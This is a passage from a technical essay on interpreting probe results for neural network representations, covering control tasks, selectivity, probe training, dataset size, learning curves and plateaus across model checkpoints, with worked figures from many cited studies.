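They assume that the random label is independent of the representation, so that I(C;R) is constant and the difference depends mainly on I(T;R) and the two KL terms. The assumption doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control task. Once the random tags are in place, the word determines its tag, so a vector that identifies the word determines the tag as well. I(C;R) then equals H(C), the first bracket shrinks to KL_C, and the second bracket is the probe's ordinary loss on the real task. Selectivity in bits becomes

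KL_C − (loss on the real task).

All of the loss on the control task is probe error. Selectivity falls whenever a probe gets better at the control task, even if its performance on the real task doesn't change.

The experiment by Zhu and Rudzicz also shows less agreement between the two criteria than they report. When they ranked their probe settings by each criterion, the rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Correlations this low mean that the two criteria will often pick different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the rankings as highly correlated because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion agreed no better, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.18.

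### A probe that fails one control and passes another

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a counterexample in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, which they put in front of GPT-2's input instead of attaching a classifier, and read the answer from the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to a set of new label symbols. For comparison, they also trained an MLP probe and a logistic regression probe, and they repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

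| Probe | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the other common test, which is whether a probe fails on a random network. The baseline for that test, always guessing the most common tag, is 12.58%. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Prompting scored 74.48% on the control task with trained vectors and 7.66% with random ones, so the trained network must have supplied something that made memorising easy, most likely word identity in a convenient form.

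This seems to contradict Hewitt and Liang, whose untrained network made memorising easier. The results probably differ because of the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, including its word vectors.

In part-of-speech probing on GPT-2, the MLP beats logistic regression by 4.5 points, but the two probes differed in more than capacity. The logistic regression received only the last layer, while the MLP received a learned mixture of all twelve. Prompting isn't a cleaner test. The prefix changes what GPT-2 computes, so the score measures what the network can be made to do rather than what a fixed vector contains.

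### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Selectivity gives each probe a single score, whereas *Pareto Probing* plots accuracy against complexity for many probes trained on the same representation. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a curve. The area under it, which the paper calls the hypervolume, summarises how well probes can do on that representation across the whole range of complexity.

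For linear probes, one measure of complexity is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, the sum of its singular values. Training minimises

loss + λ × (nuclear norm of W),

and a larger λ gives a simpler probe. To compare MLPs of different shapes, the paper uses a measure closer to a control task. It shuffles the labels and records how accurately the probe can fit them on the training set. There are two differences from Hewitt and Liang's method. The shuffling applies to individual occurrences, so the same word can have different labels, and the score comes from the training data, so it measures pure memorisation.

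Judging probes by simplicity alone gives absurd results, because the simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. For part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

The paper also trained 50 MLPs, with zero to five hidden layers, for each combination of language, representation and task. On parts of speech and dependency labels, the simple MLPs were about as accurate as the complex ones. In Turkish, the probes may still have missed information in BERT's vectors, because Pimentel and colleagues had also searched over MLPs of many sizes and still done worse with BERT than with fastText. A score that stays flat as the probe grows rules out a bigger probe as the remedy, but the probe may still have too few training examples or have settled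 on a poor solution.

*Pareto Probing* attributes the flat curves to the tasks and recommends full dependency parsing, where a small parser has to find the parent of every word in the sentence. On that task, accuracy rose with probe complexity, and the representations were easier to tell apart. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. So accuracy can plateau as probes grow simply because the task is easy, and a small probe already gets nearly all the accuracy that any probe can.

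### Control tasks in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the usual interpretation of selectivity today, which is that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe has relied on irrelevant features. However, many recent experiments differ from Hewitt and Liang's in that their control tasks assign random labels to items that never recur in the test data, so memorising those labels doesn't help the probe on the test data.

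*Cosine Misleads* (2026), for example, probes vision-language models for the answer to multiple-choice questions, and its control task gives each question a random letter from A to D. The probe is tested on new questions, so any probe should score about 25% on the control task, whatever its capacity. Selectivity is then just accuracy above chance. At the position where the models feed their own internal vectors back in as input, selectivity was below 10 points, and the paper takes this as support for its claim that the position "carries no answer-specific structure". But this only means that a linear probe scored below about 35%, which is weak evidence that the structure is absent.

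The same probes also showed signs of poor fitting. At another position they beat the control by more than 25 points, yet for three of the five models their loss was higher than that of a predictor based only on letter frequencies. This excess loss comes from the probe's data or training, which may also partly explain the low scores at the feedback position.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes of different sizes on the activations of the robot model π0.5 to predict how much of a task remains. They used a linear probe and MLPs with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, training each first on the true labels and then on shuffled ones. The gap in performance between true and shuffled labels stayed large even for the widest probes, and they conclude that the progress signal the probes read is a meaningful property of the layer.

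The conclusion is reasonable, but the gap on new trajectories is not a strict test. After a full shuffle, no probe can predict the labels of new trajectories. Progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best a probe can do is always answer 0.5, for an average error of 0.25 at any width. Only the training error can show how much a wide probe memorises. In a second, more informative control, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave a linear probe the robot's raw observations instead of π0.5's activations, with 50 training episodes of one task. On episodes from outside the training distribution, the probe on activations had an average R² of 0.81, while the one on raw observations had an R² of about −2,600, far worse than always predicting the mean. The linear probe clearly couldn't have learned the task from the raw observations.

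A control can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia language models for twelve properties. Five were statistics such as how common a word sequence is, tested on sequences that never occurred in the training data. The control probes' R² was negative for these five, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two grammatical properties, the distance between a word and the word it depends on and the word's depth in the syntax tree, selectivity was negative at all 19 training checkpoints. Wang and colleagues explain that these properties depend on context, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can read easily. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the property is missing, and the real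 scores on both tasks rose during training while the control scores barely moved.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* counts a positive result from its MLP probe only if the probe passes a control task. Most of the probes that fitted their training data had memorised it, and they scored very low on the test set. The paper acknowledges that its MLP, with two layers and 1,024 hidden units, is not the strongest possible decoder. The control task guards against false positives but not against false negatives from a probe that is too weak.

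For negative results, a larger probe is more useful than a control probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports both checks on small networks trained on formal problems such as matching brackets. Control probes stayed within 0.002 of the baseline. In the networks where a linear probe scored only 0.560 at one layer, an MLP scored 0.525. This is some evidence that the score wasn't low because the probe was linear. However, an MLP that scores below a linear probe has overfit somewhat, so it could have missed a small gain.

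Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls around position in a model's reasoning, which does recur across examples. They took activation vectors from two language models as the models wrote out their reasoning before answering a question. They copied each vector into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was right. A linear probe then had to predict this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to right answers more often, so a probe could do well just by decoding a vector's position and predicting the success rate for that position.

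They therefore used two control tasks. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between vectors and labels. Scores are AUCs (0.5 is chance) averaged over 25 tasks.

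| Model | Real task | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control measures how well a probe can score using only the position's success rate. For LLaMA, that score is 0.052 above chance, compared with 0.336 for the real probe, so position explains little of the real probe's score. All 50 probes beat this control, but the probe for Qwen on questions about causes beat it by only 0.042 and scored 0.524, close to chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that a linear probe may separate the two kinds of vector less easily on that task. They trained only linear probes, so neither control can show whether an MLP would have done better on that task, or whether any probe could score above 0.84 on LLaMA's vectors.

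## Has the probe had enough training and enough data?

Before switching to another kind of probe, a researcher can train the same probe for more steps or on more labelled examples, keeping the network frozen. Either change can reduce the gap between the trained probe and the best probe in its family, which is the last of the four parts of a probe's loss. If the score rises, the old plateau came at least partly from this gap, but a flat score is harder to interpret.

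### More steps for a linear probe

Although fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, the minimum of its training loss may be infinitely far away. Suppose that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling all the weights changes none of the predictions and makes the probe more confident in each, which lowers the loss, so no finite weights are the best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. After t steps, the weights are

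w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ gives the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of ŵ at a rate of only 1/log t.

The class a probe predicts depends only on the direction of its weights, so accuracy can still change when the training loss is already tiny. Halving an error proportional to 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction". Validation loss can rise during this period because larger weights make the probe more confident about the examples it gets wrong. A researcher who stops when validation loss stops falling may therefore stop before the direction has settled. The result covers plain gradient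 descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different direction.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) shows with a constructed case that the slow rotation can matter a great deal. Two classes separate cleanly along one direction, and the other d directions contain only noise. If d is more than half the number of training examples, the noise alone can separate the training set. The probe then keeps using the noise however long it trains, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If d is less than half, the weight on the informative direction eventually becomes much larger than the others, and test accuracy approaches 100%. Just below one half, the noise almost separates the examples. The probe can then stay near an overfitted solution for an arbitrarily long time before test accuracy rises, so even a convex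 fit can appear to have converged when it hasn't.

A penalty on large weights gives the training objective a minimum at finite weights and allows a better check than looking for a flat curve. If training minimises the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with every weight included in the penalty, and the gradient has length g, this total is at most g²/(2λ) above its minimum. With λ = 0.01 and g = 0.01, further optimisation can lower it by at most 0.005 in natural-log units, or 0.007 bits. The bound does not apply to test accuracy.

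### Step limits and failed runs

Hewitt and Liang capped the training of their probes at seven lengths, from 1,500 to 100,000 steps, to test whether early stopping makes a probe more selective. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about where accuracy levels off. For parts of speech, the cap had little effect on selectivity, but longer training could have raised accuracy on the real and control tasks by similar amounts. For dependency edges, early stopping made the MLPs more selective.

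The sweep also varies how much data the probe sees along with the number of steps. The longest run made about 40 passes over 39,832 sentences, so 1,500 steps covered only about 60% of the sentences once. By default, Hewitt and Liang also halved the learning rate after every pass that failed to lower the loss on development data, and stopped after four such passes in a row. By then the learning rate was a sixteenth of what it had been before those four passes, which can flatten a curve on its own.

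MLP probes can get stuck during training in ways that linear probes shouldn't. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, attribute imperfect optimisation to causes such as local minima and degenerate runs. But they also blame poor optimisation for one of their linear probe results, a logistic regression run that fell outside the range their theory predicted.

Failed training sometimes produces an obviously wrong score, but it can also look like missing information. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026), every MLP setting diverged on one fifth of the data for one task, which lowered the overall R² to −59.7. A linear probe on the same inputs scored 0.370. Ghorbani also trained a small convolutional network on about 290 videos to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. It ranked 54% of the pairs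 correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe ranked 78% correctly using the absolute size of the local changes between frames, which is computed from the same input, so the network's low score came from failed training rather than missing information.

If several restarts with different learning rates level off at the same score, optimisation probably isn't limiting this probe family on this dataset, though more examples might still raise the score.

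### Why perfect training accuracy proves nothing

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways a linear boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. For n points in d dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number of possible labellings, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The points must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. If n is no larger than d, the bracket contains every term of a full binomial sum and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A linear probe with at least as many activations as training examples can therefore fit any labels, including random ones.

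A constant term in the probe acts as one extra dimension, so for the four corners of the XOR square, n = 4 and d = 3. This gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are XOR and its reverse.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines how Cover derived the formula. Add one more point to n points that already have labels. If some boundary that produces those labels can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label. Otherwise the new point's label is forced. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so

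C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

At n = 2d, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) adds that in high dimensions the chance of separating random labels drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this point. So a linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit random labels for almost any dataset of up to about 8,000 examples. Beck and colleagues' critical ratio of one half is the same threshold.

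Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives the example of points that all lie in two linear subspaces, and a linear probe can fit fewer labellings of such points. But the probe can still fit any labels on a small training set if the activations in it are linearly independent. Perfect accuracy on such a set is therefore no evidence that the representation encodes the property.

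### A comparison that reversed with more data

Ghorbani ran into this problem while studying MDM, a model that generates six seconds of human movement from a text prompt. MDM starts from noise and removes it in steps, producing a provisional estimate of the finished motion at each step. Ghorbani wanted to know whether the activations contain physical information that this estimate doesn't yet show. A linear probe read 512 activations per frame, a fifth of the way through the denoising steps, and predicted how well balanced the body would be in the final motion. The baseline used a single feature, the balance calculated directly from the provisional estimate, and rescaled it.

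In a pilot study with 64 prompts, 12 of them held out for testing, the baseline scored an R² of 0.832 and the probe on the best layer scored 0.814. In the main study, which used 250 prompts, the probe scored higher, at 0.838 to the baseline's 0.783. To find out why the result changed, Ghorbani retrained both on subsets of the larger dataset. The baseline stayed at about 0.78 regardless of the number of prompts. The probe scored 0.553 with 13 training prompts, 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with all 200 or so. It overtook the baseline somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts, and the pilot had trained on only 52.

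The pilot's test set was also too small. When Ghorbani applied the pilot's split to the larger data, the difference between the two methods was −0.003, 0.022 and 0.049 across three runs.

The probe in the main study needed more prompts, even though it had many frames. Each prompt produced four motions with 30 recorded frames per motion, so 52 prompts gave up to 6,240 frames for 512 weights. But frames from one motion are very similar, and so are motions from one prompt, so more frames from the same prompts would have helped much less than more prompts.

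The probe also lost its lead when Ghorbani next trained equally well-tuned probes on the activations and on the full provisional estimate. With 50 prompts, the probe on the estimate scored 0.854 and the probe on the activations scored 0.773. With 200 prompts, they scored 0.889 and 0.863. Adding the activations to the estimate didn't improve the score. The gap was still narrowing, so the probe on the activations hadn't reached its ceiling.

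A gain of zero could also mean that the probe was too weak or the dataset too small to find anything. To rule this out, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the activations and repeated the procedure. The signal was strong enough to add 0.005 to R² if a probe made the best linear use of it, and the score rose by 0.013. This check is useful for any plateau because it measures how large an effect the whole procedure can detect. But it covers only signals like the planted one, which lay along a single direction.

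Flat stretches in these curves could also mislead. In a second version of MDM, adding the activations to the estimate of how fast a jumping body falls gave a gain of 0.022 with 50 prompts and 0.023 with 100. Those two results alone would have looked like a plateau, but the gain rose to 0.076 with 192 prompts.

### When fewer activations give a higher score

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyse how the number of activations and the number of labels interact. In their model, unlabelled data determine the m directions along which the inputs vary most, and a linear regression on those directions then learns from n labelled examples. The training error is proportional to 1 − m/n and reaches zero at m = n, as Cover's result would suggest. The part of the test error that comes from noise has a different multiplier:

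min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|.

With 512 directions, this multiplier is 1 for 256 labels, 15 for 480, 1 for 1,024 and 0.11 for 5,120. More labels can therefore make an unpenalised regression worse at first. Someone who tried only 256 and 1,024 labels would see no improvement in this part of the error, although other parts would shrink. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

Discarding some of a representation's directions can help a probe when labels are scarce. Njaradi and colleagues probed Pythia language models for whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. With 2,000 labelled sentences, probes on the checkpoints with more pretraining did better when they kept only the leading directions. With more labels, accuracy rose steadily as probes kept more directions. With only about 100 labels, the best number of directions to keep was high again, probably because sentiment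 isn't concentrated in the leading ones.

This suggests training a second linear probe with some directions removed from the vector, a test that takes little compute. Removing directions can't improve on the best possible linear probe for the full vector, because that probe could give them zero weight. If accuracy on fresh test data still rises by more than chance would explain, the probe on the full vector was losing accuracy to limited data or poor training.

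### More examples of the same kind

A learning curve can also flatten because the new examples resemble the old ones. Suppose a representation has two activations, a and b, each either 1 or −1. In one kind of example, both match the label, while in a second kind, a matches it and b is random. A linear probe that starts from zero weights and trains only on the first kind gives a and b equal weight, because they are identical in its training data. On the second kind, the probe is right when b agrees with a and its score is tied when b doesn't, so its accuracy is 75% with random tie-breaking. A million more examples of the first kind would leave it at 75%. Training on a single example of the second kind in which b is the opposite of the label makes the weight on a larger than the weight on b and raises accuracy to 100%.

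In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) found false plateaus of this sort in probes that monitor conversations with language models. The probes read one layer of Gemma-3-27B, and each detected whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, or whether a reply follows the user's instruction. They were trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models and tested on 14 separate datasets.

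On one test set for harmful replies, the average AUC rose from 0.717 with 80 training conversations to 0.742 with 170, then levelled off at 0.736 with 590. When Checkervarty trained the probe on real conversations of the same kind as each test set, the AUC was 0.99 or more on all 14 test sets. The network, layer and probe family were the same, so the plateau came from the training conversations.

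More training data of the wrong kind could lower a probe's performance. An instruction-following probe trained on one set of synthetic conversations had an AUC of 0.778 with 80 examples and 0.712 with 590. The model that wrote the conversations was given only a general description of the concept. When its prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the tests, the probe reached an AUC of 0.879.

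Checkervarty then measured how many examples each kind of conversation needs by itself. Half of the possible gain took only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the right kind, for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well one kind could stand in for another:

| Concept | AUC on other kinds after training on one | Share of the gain without a test set's own kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 95% |
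| Harmful | 0.86 | 90% |
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | about two thirds |

High-stakes probes therefore levelled off after 110 to 170 examples, while instruction probes needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this lack of transfer. The exact share depends on how one divides conversations into kinds, but the pattern also held with real data. Checkervarty cites an earlier experiment in which truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, but kept improving as researchers added datasets.

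A flat learning curve shows that more examples from the same source won't help much. To test whether different data would raise the plateau, the researcher has to add a new source, or train on part of the test distribution and score the probe on the rest.

### Reading a curve from 80 test items

Every point on a learning curve also has an error from the test set. Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on more and more examples and scores it on the same 80 items each time. These results are invented:

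| Training examples | Correct out of 80 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 70.0% | 59–79% |
| 200 | 62 | 77.5% | 67–85% |
| 400 | 65 | 81.3% | 71–88% |
| 800 | 66 | 82.5% | 73–89% |
| 1,600 | 66 | 82.5% | 73–89% |

Because the test items are the same in every row, the researcher should compare two probes by counting the items on which they disagree. The lack of improvement from the last doubling does not show that the probe has reached its ceiling at 82.5%, nor does the overlap of all five intervals show that the probe never improved.

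Suppose that going from 100 to 1,600 training examples corrected 13 answers and spoiled 3. If the extra examples had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the probe almost certainly improved. Suppose also that going from 800 to 1,600 corrected 5 answers and spoiled 5. The estimated gain from that last doubling is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the true accuracy could have risen by several points. If the two probes continued to disagree on one item in eight, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would require about 1,200 test items.

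These intervals also leave out the random variation in which training examples are drawn. Checkervarty drew eight training sets at each size, and the average gain from one size to the next still had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01. The saturation point was the size after which no further doubling gained more than 0.01, so it could easily be off by one step.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to choose dataset sizes in advance, but their formula for the training set contains an error. The formula depends on the number of different probes in the family. For a probe with D + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, they count 2³² × (D + 1) probes, but the correct number is (2³²)^(D + 1). With 4,096 activations and 65,536 examples, their count puts the trained probe within 0.039 of the best possible accuracy. The correct count gives a margin of about 1.7, which is useless because accuracy only ranges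 from 0 to 1.

Their simulations of test-set size don't depend on that formula. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to reliably detect that BERT beats averaged fixed word vectors at identifying a sentence's tense, but 4,096 sentences were enough. On the task of detecting two swapped words from BERT's vectors, even 16,384 sentences were too few to reliably detect a difference between logistic regression and an MLP with 20 hidden units. Many experiments that report a tie between a linear probe and an MLP use far fewer test items than that, so they could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

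## Does the representation go on changing after the score stops rising?

Training a probe for more steps or on more labels doesn't change the network. Researchers can also train the network for longer and fit a new probe at each checkpoint. If the score stays the same, the network may have finished learning the property, or its representation may still be changing in ways that don't affect the score.

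The representation almost certainly keeps changing, at least somewhat. Language models train on cross-entropy, which stays above zero even when the model's top guess is right, so training keeps changing the weights. It is less clear whether these changes affect how the probed property is represented, or whether they help explain why the probe's score levelled off where it did.

### Four plateaus at the start of training

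Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. The finished model had trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the plateaus in this study occur in the first 3.5% of training.

All four tasks use pairs of nearly identical sentences. In two of them, a single word reveals the answer. The "compositional" moral task keeps the verb and changes one or two mild words, so that a lie told to "protect" a brother becomes one told to "humiliate" him. The syntax task swaps words, breaks agreement or misplaces an auxiliary verb. For each task, Reblitz-Richardson trained a baseline classifier on word counts alone to measure how well vocabulary predicts the answer.

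| Task | Word-count baseline | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96.0% | 10 |
| Sentiment words | 80% | 2,000 | 97.6% | 18 |
| Compositional moral | 63% | 5,000 | 76.9% | 14 |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77.4% | 18 |

The tasks reach 70% in the order of their baselines. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as learning in stages, with morally loaded words first, moral composition second and syntax last, but acknowledges that the timing alone can't separate composition from differences in vocabulary. The order of the last two stages is also uncertain, because the compositional task reached 70% anywhere between steps 4,000 and 7,000, depending on how the pairs were split into training and test sets.

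The two single-word tasks level off about 20 points above the two harder tasks, but their baselines are 22 points higher. The probes therefore improved on the baseline by about the same amount for both pairs, although the single-word tasks had less room to improve.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the 77% plateau could reflect a limit of the network or of the method, a linear probe on averaged activations. Two unrelated tasks plateau at nearly the same score, but this match is weak evidence for a limit of the method because it could easily be chance. The compositional score had a standard deviation of 3 points across four splits, and the syntax score comes from a single split.

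The body of the paper leaves open whether the ceiling comes from the model or the probe. The conclusion calls the coincidence "a probe-side property at 1B", as if this were settled, but then adds that testing larger models would show which of the two is responsible.

### What goes into the 77%

The figure is an average over all 16 layers. Once the network has learned the compositional distinction, probes detect it best in layers 8 to 10, so the average includes many layers where they detect it less well. In the finished model, the probe at layer 7 scored 85.8%.

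The compositional probe also trained on little data, only 160 pairs (320 sentences) with 2,048 activations per sentence. Cover's result implies that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of so few examples with that many activations, and Reblitz-Richardson used no penalty on large weights. More pairs might therefore raise the score. The test set had 80 sentences, so each sentence accounts for 1.25 points of the score at any one layer.

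A second experiment gives a higher score at the same checkpoint. The compositional pairs come in four types, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or a person's role changes. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. Accuracy on the held-out type levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000 and was 83% at step 36,000.

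This should be the harder test, and the probe had slightly fewer training pairs (150 instead of 160), yet it scored six points higher. The most likely explanation is that the 83% isn't an average over all the layers. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't state which layer it comes from, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if both results came from the same kind of linear probe on averaged activations, 77% can't be a general limit of the method.

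Probe accuracy on held-out types was 84.8% in the finished model, less than two points higher than at step 36,000, although the network had trained on 29 times as many tokens. Both figures come from the same test, so they are comparable if the layer was chosen in the same way. With 200 test pairs in all, the gain could be chance. Longer training of the network apparently did little for this probe, which leaves the network's size, the shortage of labelled pairs and the linear probe family as possible limits. The last two are easy to test on the existing checkpoints, by writing more pairs and by fitting an MLP.

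Reblitz-Richardson also takes the held-out result as proof that the network derives moral meaning from context, because a word-count classifier scored only 60% on the same test. That baseline is too weak, because word counts contain no information about words that never occurred in training. Vectors for single words usually place "protect", "safe" and "innocent" closer to each other than to "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", and a probe could use that similarity to transfer between types without any context. Pairs such as "hungry" and "wealthy" are harder to explain this way. A probe on fixed word vectors, like the fastText baseline that Pimentel and colleagues used, would show how much the context adds.

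### Would a larger model settle it?

Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the experiment with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. If the compositional score rises with size and the syntax score doesn't, the model was limiting the compositional score; otherwise, the probe was. The study didn't include this test, and nobody else appears to have published it. A follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), includes OLMo-2 7B, but with probes for other moral distinctions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* covers OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, but it reports scores from the best layer of each, which can't be compared with an average over all layers.

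The rule for interpreting the result is also flawed. Syntax scores probably rise with model size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports linear probes on 25 models and 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B. Model size was the best predictor of success. If the syntax score rose at 7B too, anyone following Reblitz-Richardson's rule would conclude that the probe was the limit, whatever happened to the compositional score. Yet we would also expect both scores to rise with model size if the smaller model had been the limit.

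Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the larger network contains more information. OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 activations per layer, twice as many as the 1B model, so its linear probe has twice as many weights. The larger network might also contain the same information in a form that suits a linear probe better. It has 32 layers instead of 16, which changes what an average over layers means. Projecting the larger vectors down to 2,048 dimensions would give both probes the same number of weights, but it wouldn't remove any difference in form.

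With far more labels, probe scores can keep improving long after step 36,000. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* includes truth probes each trained on a million labels. On OLMo-3 7B, their error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. On the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage. With so many labels, a shortage of data explains little of the early error, so the network must have gained information about truth or made that information easier to read. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a truth probe on Pythia-6.9B also improved steadily between steps 3,000 and 80,000, although the model's memorisation score levelled off during that period.

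The single-word plateau seems to last. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends every token through eight of its 64 small subnetworks. On the moral-word task, probe accuracy at the best layer was 92.1% after 20 billion training tokens and 93.7% after 5 trillion.

### How much noise a probe survives

Accuracy measures only whether examples fall on the correct side of the probe's boundary, not how far they are from it. To detect changes that accuracy misses, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on ordinary activations, then added random Gaussian noise to the test activations, raising it in steps (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100) until accuracy dropped below 60%. The noise level at which this happens is called the critical noise.

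For a linear probe, we can work out what this measures. The probe computes w·h + b, and the distance of a representation h from the boundary is

m = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every activation moves h towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ. An example that the probe classifies correctly at distance m therefore stays correctly classified with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe classified every test example correctly without noise, and all of them lay at distance m, accuracy would fall to 60% at σ = m/0.253, or about 4m.

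Critical noise thus measures how far the examples lie from the boundary. Reblitz-Richardson says it also reflects redundancy, meaning the network stores the same distinction in many activations. Redundancy affects critical noise by increasing this distance. If k activations each equal +a for one class and −a for the other, the best boundary lies a√k from every example.

Critical noise fell sharply after accuracy on moral words levelled off. Averaged over the layers, it dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 10.6 at step 20,000 and 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. On these figures, the representation became much more fragile during the plateau.

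But distance depends on the size of the activations. If every activation shrinks to a quarter of its size, m and the critical noise shrink by the same factor, even though the classes are just as easy to separate. Reblitz-Richardson tested for this by rescaling the activations of each layer at each checkpoint to the same root-mean-square size, then retraining the probes. The average critical noise was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The noise levels are so far apart that one layer moving from 10 to 30 would raise a 16-layer average by 1.25, about the whole difference.

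The correction also changes the compositional result. Its raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 during the plateau, while the corrected value rose from 4.1 to 5.9. Reblitz-Richardson calls this flat, though it is an increase of 44%. Four layers moving from 3 to 10 would produce this increase, so it is weak evidence of a more robust representation. The corrected values don't support the growing fragility seen in the raw figures.

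Reblitz-Richardson reports this correction and recommends it for comparisons between layers, but the paper's conclusion still lists the moral-word trajectory among the cases where critical noise reveals what accuracy misses.

Scale also explains much of the difference between OLMoE and OLMo-2 1B. Probes for moral words reached 99.0% on both models, but the average critical noise was 0.92 on OLMoE and 3.81 on OLMo-2. In the follow-up with separate probes for six moral categories, correcting for scale reduced the gap from a factor of 2.3 to 1.2.

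One contrast remains, though it is smaller. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writings. The best layer's accuracy on moral words ended at 74% or 75% in all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, at 5.63, compared with 7.38 for the stories and 6.94 for Darwin.

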